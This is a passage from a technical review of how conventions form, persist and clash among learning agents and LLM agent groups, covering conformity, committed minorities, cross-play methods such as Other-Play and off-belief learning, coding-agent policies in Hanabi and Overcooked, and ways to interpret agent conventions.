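An engineer would usually want the robots to keep the convention through the first four changes and abandon it after the fifth. These aims conflict because following the majority helps the robots resist noise and minorities, but also keeps them on the old side when the other side becomes better.

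### How stability turns into rigidity

Suppose nearly everyone in the driving game keeps left, and keeping right now earns a bonus of $h$ whatever the other driver does. The advantage of keeping left falls to $2p-1-h$, and the share that keeps left in the next round becomes

$$p'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b(2p-1-h)}}$$

Any positive bonus makes both-right better for everyone than both-left. But a driver who switches alone gives up a match worth 1 to gain $h$, so a small bonus won't move the group. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, derive the exact limit for an equivalent formula. They also derive how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn a majority. Applied to a large group of drivers, their equations give these values:

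| Responsiveness $b$ | Share keeping left, with no bonus | Bonus for keeping right that ends the convention | Stubborn right-keepers that end it, per 100 ordinary drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 75% | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.14 | 10 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.27 | 19 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 0.54 | 41 |

More responsive drivers follow the convention more consistently and resist a larger minority, but they also miss larger gains from switching. At $b=8$ the group stays on the left, where each driver receives 1, even if each would receive 1.5 when both drive on the right. Reducing exploration after training raises $b$, which makes the convention harder to disrupt but also harder to replace with a better one.

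The change is also hard to reverse. If a bonus of 0.3 moves the drivers to the right at $b=4$, they stay there when the bonus disappears. Physicists call this hysteresis, meaning that the group's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions.

De Marzo and colleagues fitted their formula to groups of language-model agents. At each step, one agent reads a list of all the others' positions on a question, then states its own. The agents have no memory and get no reward for agreeing, so their positions aren't strictly conventions, but the agents still conform. The formula fitted almost all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opposed positions. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the region where a group can get stuck on the position its members don't favour, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 Mini.

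One question was about the classification of sex and gender. Groups of 50 Gemma agents that started evenly split always moved to the same side, but groups that started with 90% on the other side nearly always stayed there. When 35 stubborn agents joined a group and later left, the group stayed where they had pushed it. But on renewable energy, the agents' own preference was strong enough to bring the group back even after 225 stubborn agents had joined and left.

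### Noise and failed members

In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 tests on teams that control robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power-grid voltage. They measured robustness as the reward a team earns during a disturbance, and resilience as the reward it earns afterwards, starting from the state the disturbance left. For example, a pair of corridor robots is robust if it keeps delivering with a faulty sensor, and resilient if it can return to separate lanes after the fault has put both robots in the same one.

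The researchers disturbed the agents' observations, their actions or the physical environment. For observations and actions, they disturbed either every agent slightly or a single agent more strongly. Teams that earned more reward under normal conditions also coped better with mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. How well a team coped with one kind of disturbance also poorly predicted how well it coped with another. A team might withstand noise in everyone's actions and still fail when one agent had a faulty sensor, so engineers have to test each kind of disturbance separately.

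Parameter sharing reduced reward, robustness and resilience on average. Li and colleagues suggest that sharing makes it harder for a network to learn what is specific to each agent, and makes it depend too heavily on the other agents following the same policy. They still recommend sharing for similar agents, which would include most corridor robots. The algorithms they tested, MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, all use centralised critics, so the results don't show whether such a critic makes a team more robust. They also measured reward rather than conventions, and noise can lower reward by making robots slow or clumsy even if they all still keep right.

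*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control* (2023), a survey of self-driving vehicles, suggests that centralised training can produce more robust policies, but warns that a central controller is a single point of failure. That warning applies to a controller that stays in operation, but not to a critic used only in training.

A complete breakdown is harder to handle than noise, because the remaining agents may have to take over the missing one's part. *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (2022) notes that hardware and software faults make such crashes common, and proposes preparing teams for them in training. The type of convention probably matters. If all robots keep right, the others can carry on when one stops, but if the rule is "robot A goes first" and A breaks down at the entrance, robot B may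 wait forever.

### Growth, crowding and turnover

A larger group is less likely to lose its convention by chance. In the earlier stag hunt example, ten hunters abandon stag about once in 500,000 rounds, because it takes four simultaneous mistakes. With twenty hunters it takes eight, which happens about once in 90 billion rounds. A larger group is also less likely to escape a bad convention by chance, such as everyone hunting hare.

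*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that when language-model agents played a simple coordination game in groups above a critical size, the outcomes matched those of a deterministic model, in which the starting conditions determine the convention. The effect of group size was nonlinear and differed between language models.

A group that grows without gaining space also becomes more crowded. Yamaguchi varied both group size and crowding, using square grids with sides of 8, 16, 24 and 32 cells and placing agents on 3% to 50% of the cells. Teams ranged from two to 288 agents. The study ran 19 combinations of grid size and density with 50 random seeds each, leaving out the largest grid at the highest density because it required too much computation. A test counted as a success only if every agent reached the shared goal.

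Teams coordinated reliably on small, sparse grids and almost never succeeded on larger or more crowded ones. Between these extremes, coordination was fragile. For example, 18 agents on the grid of side 24 repeatedly learned to arrive close together and then lost the ability. Yamaguchi attributes this instability to non-stationarity and the failures at high density to noisy updates.

Some of this collapse may come from how success was measured. If each agent independently had a 99% chance of arriving, a team of two would succeed 98% of the time and a team of 288 only 6% of the time. Episodes also ended once the team's total reward reached 0.8 per agent. If the tests used the same rule, a large team's episode could end before its last members arrived.

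The shared replay buffer of 100,000 steps may also distort the comparison between team sizes. If each agent's step takes one entry, two agents on the smallest grid add at most 128 entries per episode, so the buffer holds about 780 episodes or more. The team of 288 can add about 55,000 entries per episode, so the buffer may hold fewer than two episodes. The small teams would then have learned from much older experience than the large ones. Agents with separate buffers would not have this difference, so they might fail at other sizes and densities, or for other reasons.

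The pattern disappeared when Yamaguchi removed the agents' identifiers, but the reported results for that test cover only grids of side 8 and 16, with 25 seeds. Yamaguchi also trained every team from scratch at its final size, so the experiment shows where coordination can form. Testing whether a convention survives growth would require adding agents to a team that already has one.

Turnover is easier to analyse than to find evidence on. Suppose that at any time a share $r$ of drivers are newcomers who toss a coin. The convention then survives as long as

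$$(1-r)\,\frac{b}{2}>1$$

At $b=4$ the convention survives if fewer than half of the drivers are newcomers, but at $b=2.2$ it fails once newcomers exceed 9%. The pecking orders that Rachum and colleagues studied largely survived when four of the six agents were replaced, which fits the more optimistic case. But the agents were replaced only once, and the newcomers then had time to learn, so a steady stream of new robots would be a harder test.

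### Committed minorities in a naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested how large a determined minority has to be to overturn a convention. Their language-model agents met in random pairs, and each picked a name from a list of letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt contained its last five interactions but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a group.

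Groups of 24 agents choosing from ten possible names settled on one, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested. Groups of up to 200 agents agreed about as quickly.

The groups' choice of name was not purely random. In a version with only two names, Q and M, agents without any history picked each about half the time. But all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents settled on M, as did all 40 Llama 3.1 groups, 36 of 40 Llama 2 groups and 26 of 40 Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups. The Claude result is weak evidence of a bias, since fair coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

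For Llama 3.1, the bias appeared only once the agents had some history, so testing single agents without any would have missed it. After a mismatch, an agent nearly always switched to its partner's name. After failing with M and then Q, an agent went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, about 56% of choices were M, close to the 55% imbalance that was enough to produce a convention in the driving game.

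Ashery and colleagues then started groups with everyone agreed on one name and added agents that always used the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the whole group:

| Model | Group size | To overturn M, the favoured name | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
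| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any pressure from committed agents, while Llama 2 groups gave up M only when the committed agents were no longer a minority. In theoretical models, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranges from 10% to 40%, and Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people that supports about 25%. Their own results suggest that no single figure applies to language models.

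If members of a large group copy the majority of their last five partners, committed agents take over once they make up about a sixth of the group, which would be four in a group of 24. If members remember only three partners, a ninth is enough. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three interactions in this test, so their low thresholds aren't directly comparable with the others. For three of the models, the researchers counted only takeovers within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded given more time.

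Agents can interact without ever forming a convention to overturn. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents with more than two million registered members. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that its members barely adapted to one another and reached no stable consensus. Unlike agents in a naming game, which lose points whenever they fail to match, agents posting on Moltbook have no such direct reason to conform.

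### Memory instead of learning

The agents in the naming game are language models whose networks stay fixed, and they adapt only because each new prompt contains their recent interactions. After five meetings with committed agents, nothing in an agent's memory supports the old name. By contrast, a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 still keeps 59% of its old estimate after five updates ($0.9^5$), so a committed minority would probably need longer to change the Q-learner's behaviour. The thresholds for language models therefore may not carry over to reinforcement learners.

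Many trained agents also stop learning once they are deployed. The minority that shifted the berry colour in Köster and colleagues' experiments did so among agents that were still learning. If corridor robots have fixed policies, a minority that keeps left can't convert them and may keep colliding with them. Such robots can't adapt to take advantage of a new loading bay either.

Memory also interacts with the network of who meets whom. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 naming games on eight networks of 16 agents, in which each agent could meet only three neighbours. The agents remembered two, five or ten interactions. Four of the networks had links spread across the whole group, while in the other four, agents mostly met within tight clusters. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call the clustered networks "centralized", a usage unrelated to centralised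 training.

| | Memory of 2 | Memory of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread-out networks: final share of matches | 99.6% | 85.2% |
| Clustered networks: final share of matches | 94.2% | 89.1% |
| Spread-out networks: meetings until settled | 419 | 615 |
| Clustered networks: meetings until settled | 926 | 190 |

A group had "settled" once it reached its final number of names, which was often more than one. When agents had a long memory, clustered groups settled quickly because each cluster kept using a local name. Agents that linked different clusters matched less often than others because their neighbours used different names from one another.

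Longer memories left more competing names in both types of network. This agrees with Shoham and Tennenholtz's finding that forgetting old meetings helps a group agree. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert didn't disturb their groups once the groups had settled, but a cluster whose members remember ten successful meetings would probably be slow to adopt a name its neighbours use.

A rule based on what partners had recently done also fitted the agents' choices better than a rule based on which names had earned the agent most. This is another reason to be cautious about applying these results to reinforcement learners.

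Yang and colleagues studied two groups of 100 learners that do update their values, varying how often members of one group met members of the other. When more than 20% of meetings were between the groups, both always adopted the same convention. Below that, they sometimes settled on opposite ones. At $b=4$, the driving-game formula gives nearly the same limit. Two groups can keep to opposite sides only if less than about 19% of their meetings are with each other. If few robots cross between a building and its new wing, the robots in the wing could develop their own convention for which side of the corridor to use.

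### Supervised and unsupervised groups under the same pressure

Few studies have put centrally and independently trained teams through the same disturbance. The closest comparison comes from Yang and colleagues, whose learners report to supervisors that pool the learners' experience and send back advice. Yang and colleagues placed agents with a fixed choice among supervised and unsupervised learners in a game with two equally good conventions. For the same number of fixed agents, the unsupervised learners were more likely to adopt the fixed agents' convention. They attribute this to the supervisor's advice, which weakens the influence of an agent's neighbours.

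In a population of 500 learners in 20 groups, a minority of agents with a fixed convention spread it faster as supervisors than as ordinary members. When Yang and colleagues disabled some of the supervisors, the population still reached a convention, more slowly than before but faster than learners with no supervisors.

A minority that arrived after the convention had formed needed to be larger than one present from the start. In the two-action game, supervised learners switched reliably only when there were more than 50 fixed agents. The minority's position in the network may matter as much as its size, though. In one game with three actions, Yang and colleagues replaced the 20 best-connected agents in a settled population of 100, and the other 80 gradually switched to the newcomers' convention. As the number of actions increased, late minorities had less effect, and eventually none.

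None of these minorities promoted a better convention than the existing one. If they had, the supervised groups' greater resistance could have been a disadvantage. But supervisors with pooled reports might notice that another joint action has a higher payoff and advise everyone to switch at the same time, which separate learners can't arrange. A researcher could test which effect is stronger by changing the payoffs after a convention has formed and measuring how long groups with and without supervisors take to leave it.

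## Whether agents can work with partners from another training run

A convention can be stable within one group of agents and still fail with an agent from another training run. Decentralised learning does not appear to reduce this problem, judging by most cross-play scores, which measure how well agents from separate runs work together. In principle it could help, because an agent that never receives its partner's observations or policy during training has less to specialise in and so might cooperate with a wider range of partners.

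### Drivers from different runs

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained groups of ten agents to drive around a grid. An agent earned 1 point for each goal it reached, and lost 5 points for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. Each agent had its own policy parameters and could detect only nearby agents. Over 20 runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent from one run earned less when the researchers placed it with nine agents that drove on the other side.

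The same problem appeared in their second task, which used a centralised critic. A speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, which has to go to that landmark. A language needs a different symbol for each landmark, so there are at least 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible languages. Pairs that trained together did well, but a speaker and a listener from different runs couldn't communicate.

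Co-training is the likely cause in both tasks, because agents that learn in the same run adapt to each other with or without a centralised critic. A theorem by Lyu and colleagues may explain why the type of critic matters so little. If centralised and decentralised critics are both accurate, they give the same policy update on average, so they amplify the same chance imbalance.

Lerer and Peysakhovich, like Hu and colleagues, use "centralised training" for any training alongside one's eventual partners. Such training produces private conventions even when the agents learn independently within a shared run. This loose use of the term may have encouraged the idea that independent learning solves the problem. Neither paper compares the cross-play of agents that differ only in their critic, so the choice of critic could still have a small effect.

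### Twenty observed actions

Lerer and Peysakhovich also found a cheap way to prepare a newcomer for an existing group. The newcomer trains in a simulation of all ten drivers, and each simulated driver $i$ learns to increase

$$J_i+\lambda\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

The first term is the usual expected reward. The second rewards the simulated driver for matching its real counterpart's actions in a small set of observations $D_i$.

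Twenty observed actions, two from each driver, were enough for newcomers trained with reinforcement learning to drive on the correct side of the road. Imitating the same 20 actions without reinforcement learning didn't work, because they cover very few of the situations a driver meets. The observations are needed only to select one of two equilibria, and the newcomer can learn everything else from rewards in the simulation. The method assumes that the simulation is accurate and that the group already follows a stable convention.

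Observations can also lead agents to a convention they would not find alone. In a stag hunt on a grid, two agents each earn 5 if they step on the stag together, while a plant gives 1 to whoever reaches it. Independent learners did not settle on hunting the stag in any run, but newcomers given a moderate number of observations of experienced hunters often did.

### Other-Play in a three-action game

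If the designer can't observe the future partners, another option is to avoid arbitrary choices altogether. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, use this game as an example:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Action 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents that train together agree on action 1 or action 2 and earn a reward of 2. If half the runs settle on each action, agents from different runs earn 0 on average. They would earn 1 if they all chose action 3.

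Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, finds action 3 as follows:

1. The designer lists the symmetries of the task, meaning the ways to relabel it that change nothing important. Here one can swap actions 1 and 2.
2. At the start of each episode, the training program randomly chooses a relabelling for each agent.
3. Each agent acts under its own labels, so one agent's action 1 may be the other's action 2.
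4. The agents update their policies as usual to increase the reward.

Suppose each agent chooses action 1 or 2 with total probability $s$. When both do so, the random labels make a match and a mismatch equally likely, so they earn 0 on average. Otherwise they earn 1. The average reward is therefore $1-s^2$, which is highest when both always choose action 3.

Other-Play works only if the task has a reasonable option that doesn't depend on breaking a tie. The driving game has no such option. With randomly swapped labels, every policy earns 1/2, so Other-Play can't determine which side corridor robots should keep to. The designer also has to know the task's symmetries, and the partner's designer has to use the same method. Even then, as Treutlein and colleagues showed, some tasks have several incompatible Other-Play solutions.

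Both designers also need the same description of the task, which is unlikely if two firms each build their own simulator. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) relax this requirement in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* by training agents on many tasks and giving them only a noisy version of each.

In 2020, Other-Play raised cross-play scores in two-player Hanabi by shuffling the game's five interchangeable colours during training. One method's score rose from 2.5 to 15.3 out of 25, and a stronger variant's rose from 17.7 to 22.1. Twenty people from a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with an ordinary self-play agent. Shuffling the colours didn't remove every private convention, since agents could still use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

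### Off-belief learning and the price of a clear signal

Off-belief learning restricts what an agent can infer from its partner's past actions. In one example game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn a light on or off without penalty, show Bob the animal for a penalty of 3, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob earns 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one, or can take 1 instead of guessing. Agents that train together use the light as a code and earn 10. Two codes work equally well, and a pair whose members use different codes earns −10.

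At the first level of off-belief learning, Bob interprets the light as if Alice had chosen at random. The light carries no information, so a guess is worth 0 on average and Bob takes the 1. Showing the animal works whatever Alice intended, so Alice gives up 3 to show it and the pair earns 7. Each later level interprets actions as if an agent from the level below had taken them. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) describes the first level as free of conventions by construction and later levels as using progressively more.

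The method needs a simulator that can replay hypothetical situations, and it works best when some actions have a clear meaning without prior agreement. It is also slow to train. Forkel and colleagues report that six levels for two-player Hanabi took more than 240 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 40 hours for a run of independent PPO.

### More exploration, fewer private codes

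Forkel and colleagues found a simpler remedy. PPO usually adds a small bonus for random behaviour. A large enough bonus prevents a convention in the driving game, so independent PPO doesn't always produce private conventions. Forkel and colleagues also proved a similar result for every Dec-POMDP. If the bonus is above some threshold, exact policy gradient learning with a tabular policy reaches the same policy from every starting point, and that policy doesn't break any symmetries. After training, each agent takes its most likely action every time.

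A larger bonus transformed cross-play in Hanabi and had little effect on self-play:

| Players | Self-play, small bonus | Cross-play, small bonus | Self-play, larger bonus | Cross-play, larger bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The same independent algorithm therefore gave some of the worst cross-play scores and some of the best. How much the agents explored affected these scores far more than whether the algorithm was independent.

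The remedy fails when a good solution needs precise coordination. Suppose showing the animal reduces the reward by 8 instead of 3. Showing it is still the best option without a code, since the pair earns 2 when Bob guesses correctly. But if Bob always guesses and is right with probability $c$, Alice's expected reward is $-8+10c-10(1-c)=20c-18$. This exceeds the safe reward of 1 only if Bob is right more than 95% of the time, compared with 70% when the reduction is 3. With a bonus large enough to remove the private codes, Bob acts too randomly, and Alice learns to end the game.

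### Unfamiliar situations

Agents can score poorly in cross-play even when their conventions don't clash. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) changed the cat-and-dog game so that Alice can press any of several buttons, each of which turns on a light that reveals the animal. Bob can always guess correctly, so the pair needs no code. Bobs trained in self-play still failed with new partners, because each had learned only about the buttons its own Alice pressed.

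Many researchers have tested coordination in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes. Gessler and colleagues trained agents from a wider range of starting situations, collected by pairing agents from different runs. This reduced the gap between self-play and cross-play scores from 61 to 8 points in one kitchen, from 104 to 44 in another, and from 118 to 71 in a third. They conclude that unfamiliar situations caused most of the gap, although in the third kitchen the change removed only 40% of it. The agents always trained with their own partners, but the starting situations may have given them some information about other runs.

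The Overcooked V2 benchmark has kitchens where only one cook can see the recipe. In the "grounded" kitchens, a cook can give up some reward to reveal it. In the "test-time" kitchens, the pair can work out a code from whether each delivery succeeds. In the "demo" kitchens, one cook can infer the recipe from the ingredients the other adds. In all three, training from a wider range of starting situations didn't close the gap between how well agents work with partners from their own training run and with partners from another.

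### Policies written as code

By November 2026, the best cross-play scores on Overcooked V2 came from policies that language models had written as computer programs. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model up to two hours to write and test a program. They told the model to maximise the score with independently written partners, but let it test its program only in self-play. They isolated each run and worded its instructions differently. The finished program chose actions without calling the model.

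In Yokai, a cooperative card game in which players must track hidden cards, GPT-6 Astra's programs nearly eliminated the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. With nine cards and perfect memory, they scored 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 in cross-play, while independent PPO scored 7.5 and 1.6. A larger exploration bonus raised PPO's cross-play score to 4.1, and Other-Play reached 4.8. In a harder version with imperfect memory, Astra's programs scored 6.5 in cross-play, Other-Play scored 0, and pairs of people averaged 5.7 over 25 games.

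The PPO score may not come from fully separate learners. Chirra and colleagues describe self-play agents as training with "copies of themselves", which suggests a shared network, but they are describing self-play in general, not the specific setup of the Yokai baseline. The traffic agents each have their own parameters, so they are clearer evidence that separate learners can form private conventions.

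The next table shows self-play and cross-play scores on Overcooked V2. The best earlier results include MEP, which trains an agent with a deliberately varied population, and GAMMA, which generates simulated partners:

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play training | Best earlier cross-play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo, simple | 172 / 36 | 112 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo, wide | 195 / 40 | 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
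| Grounded, simple | 154 / −55 | 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 / −12 | 83 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 / −81 | 7 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 / −30 | 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |

The programs scored somewhat lower than ordinary agents only in self-play in the grounded kitchens, probably because of the fee for revealing the recipe. Agents that train together can avoid this fee by using a private code, such as placing an ingredient on a counter. Paying the fee made the programs far more reliable with other partners.

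These results overturn an earlier finding. According to Chirra and colleagues, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reported that older models, such as GPT-5.2, coordinated poorly even in simple games. Newer models and repeated testing both seem to have helped. When Astra wrote its programs for Yokai with nine cards and perfect memory in one attempt, without testing them, their cross-play score was 5.7.

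The results also depended on the goal the models were given. When Chirra and colleagues asked models to maximise only the self-play score, the more capable models scored higher in self-play but had a larger gap between their self-play and cross-play scores. Models can therefore also write programs with private conventions, even though each model works alone.

All runs of a model start from the same pretrained network, so the programs are not fully independent. They may agree partly because they share biases, like Köster and colleagues' agents, whose common design favoured bright berries. However, programs by Astra and Fable, models built by different companies, also worked well together. Chirra and colleagues also created two new kitchens, where Astra's cross-play scores were 66 and 77, compared with 31 and 36 for independent PPO. Memorised solutions therefore can't explain all of the success,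 but general knowledge from pretraining might explain much of it. People also rely on common knowledge when they cooperate with strangers.

### Learning with changing partners

Training with changing partners in a large population helps an agent work with others in that population, because it can't rely on one individual's habits. Defenders of decentralised learning could point out that most of these reinforcement learners always trained with the same partners. Changing partners did help the drivers that Mukherjee and colleagues studied within their own populations. But only about half of those populations kept left, so a driver from one would still fail in about half of the others.

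Changing partners during training may not be enough, as the lever game shows. In this game, matching on any of nine levers pays 1, and matching on the tenth pays 0.9. If a designer trains a newcomer with nine fixed partners, each always pulling a different one of the first nine levers, the newcomer earns 1/9 on average from any of those levers and nothing from the tenth, because no partner pulls it. The newcomer therefore has no reason to learn to pull the tenth lever, although strangers who both pulled it would earn 0.9. Hu and colleagues found that training a population in Hanabi didn't lead to high cross-play scores.

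Varied partners are more useful when agents meet repeatedly and can remember earlier rounds. A newcomer that copies its partner's last lever would earn an average of 0.96 per round over 20 rounds with a partner that always pulls the same lever. But two newcomers that both copy would keep swapping levers if they started on different ones.

Fictitious co-play is one way to train an agent to work with partners from another training run. The designer trains several pairs in self-play, saves copies from different stages of training, and then trains a new agent with all of these copies as partners. This assumes that future partners will resemble the saved ones. On Overcooked V2, it was the only method Gessler and colleagues tested whose average cross-play score was positive in every kitchen, but its highest average was only 46. They suggest that a larger population of partners might have helped.

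### Partners that can also adapt

An agent that has met only fixed partners learns to follow, even when its partner could switch to something better. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, train agents to test for this:

1. They train a population in self-play, in which each agent follows one fixed convention.
2. They measure cross-play between all pairs and group agents that score similarly with the same partners. Each group represents a convention.
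3. They train followers with partners from only some of the groups, so that each follower can adapt to some conventions but not all.
4. They train the final agent with both the fixed agents and the followers.

The final agent learns to try a better convention first and to switch to its partner's if the partner doesn't follow. In a 20-round matching game with a fixed partner, it typically took three to six rounds to switch, while agents trained with most other methods took one to three.

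Sriraman and colleagues also tested their method on a task where agents meet at one of six landmarks and on a simulated manufacturing task. They report that when some conventions were worth more than others, the method produced gains of 10–50% with adaptive partners and losses of 0–5% with fixed ones. The loss was sometimes larger, as in one version of the manufacturing task, where the better of their two variants scored 74 with fixed partners and the best earlier method scored 81.

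ConventionPlay supports the reply about changing partners, but the benefit doesn't come from decentralisation, because a designer has to collect the agents, compare them and decide who trains with whom. The tests also use tasks in which any two agents that follow the same convention are compatible. The corridor robots would need an additional signal to assign the roles in their standoff.

### Conventions supplied by people

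People often agree on a convention before they start. In Hanabi, many players follow a written set called the H-group conventions, in which a hint about a 5 can mean "don't discard this card". *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) notes that people can also do well without such an agreement.

Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents the first level of the H-group conventions. They then paired the resulting programs with two kinds of test partner: bots trained on records of human games, and the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows the written conventions. The table shows the two-player scores:

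| Method | Self-play | Cross-play between runs | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Independent PPO, larger bonus | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.7 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 12.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra with conventions | 21.5 | 21.1 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
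| Claude Fable 5.1 with conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid of PPO and Astra's program | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

The coding agents clearly trail the best reinforcement learners in self-play and in cross-play between runs. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that keeps track of what a long series of moves implies.

High cross-play between runs also poorly predicts how well agents play with other partners. The larger exploration bonus raised PPO's cross-play score by almost nine points, but its score with the human-like bots fell by two. Agents from different runs can play well together and still play unlike people. Fukushima and Puphal tested agents at five levels of off-belief learning and found that people's success in Hanabi depends more on conventions than the agents' success does at any of those levels.

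Much of the human advantage came from hints that indicate a card other than the ones they name. One example is the finesse, for three or more players, in which a hint about one player's card prompts a player between the hinter and that player to play a card that has to go before it. In three-player games, Astra's programs started a finesse at 43% of opportunities with the written conventions and at 0.35% without them.

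The hybrid is a neural network that learns through self-play with a larger exploration bonus and a reward for matching the program's actions, an idea similar to Lerer and Peysakhovich's. It reached nearly the same self-play and cross-play scores as the best reinforcement learners and had the highest scores with both kinds of bot. In four- and five-player games, though, it did no better with the Will-Hanabi bot than the program alone.

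Written conventions help only if the model can turn them into working code. GPT-5.6 Luna's self-play score fell from 13.8 to 1.5 when it received them. A rule such as "keep right" is much easier to implement, so two firms whose robots share a corridor could probably avoid a clash by agreeing on a side before training them.

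## Whether people can understand the conventions agents form

If two firms agree that their robots will keep right, anyone who uses the corridor can ask what the rule is. If the robots settled on a rule themselves, somebody has to work it out from their behaviour or their networks. "Understanding" the rule could then mean three things:

- Describing the group's pattern, for example that 95% of the robots keep right.
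- Predicting what a particular robot will do in a new situation, such as when it meets a robot that keeps left.
- Explaining the computation inside the robot, meaning which inputs its network uses and how they lead to an action.

None of these guarantees the others. An engineer with a copy of the network can predict a robot's actions by running the network in a simulator, without being able to describe or explain the convention. An observer who knows that 95% of the robots keep right may not be able to predict what they will do when a broken one blocks the right-hand lane.

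The conventionality measure of Köster and colleagues only describes conventions. The dominance graphs of Rachum and colleagues also allow some prediction, because a ranking of six agents indicates who will usually yield in each of the 15 pairs. Policies written as code come closest to an explanation because a person can read the rules, although a long program can be hard to follow. Interpreting neural networks requires other tools.

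### Tables of responses

One simple tool is a table of how one player's action depends on the other's last action. In two-player Hanabi there are 20 possible actions: playing or discarding any of five cards, and giving a hint about any of five colours or five numbers. An analyst records many games and fills in a 20 × 20 table with

$$P(a^i_{t+1}\mid a^j_t)$$

which is how often player $i$ responds with each action after each action by player $j$. Researchers have used such tables to compare Hanabi agents. A simplified version, with invented numbers, might look like this:

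| Partner's last action | Play fifth card | Play another card | Discard | Give a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint about a colour | 80% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Hint about a number | 10% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Discard | 5% | 10% | 25% | 60% |

The top row of the table would reveal a private code in which a hint about any colour means "play your fifth card". A reader could also use it to predict roughly what a player will do after such a hint. But the table averages over many situations, so it doesn't show what was different in the other 20% of cases, and it doesn't explain anything about the network.

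A strong dependence can come from the rules of the game rather than from a convention. Hanabi players need a token to give a hint and get one back when they discard, so some of the 60% in the bottom row could come from these rules.

The opposite error, missing a real convention, is also possible. If all the corridor robots always keep right, they follow a perfect convention. But each robot does the same thing whatever its partner did last, so every row of the table is identical and the table shows no dependence. A record of their usual moves can't show whether a robot would do better to switch sides if the others did.

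### Influence measured in bits

An analyst can also reduce such a table to one number, the mutual information between the two actions:

$$I=\sum_{a^j,\,a^i}p(a^j,a^i)\log_2\frac{p(a^j,a^i)}{p(a^j)\,p(a^i)}$$

One measure of coordination is how much, in bits, one agent's action reveals about another's next action. Grupen's doctoral thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), used a measure of this kind on three pursuers chasing an evader. The pursuers learned separately and could not send messages, so they could influence one another only through their positions. At first they were faster than the evader and learned from a scripted chase. Training then reduced their speed until they had to work together.

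The trained pursuers could catch an evader that moved twice as fast as they did. They exchanged up to 0.375 bits per step on average, compared with at most 0.15 for the alternatives. For scale, two agents that each choose between two equally likely actions share about 0.375 bits if their choices match 84% of the time, and about 0.15 if they match 72% of the time.

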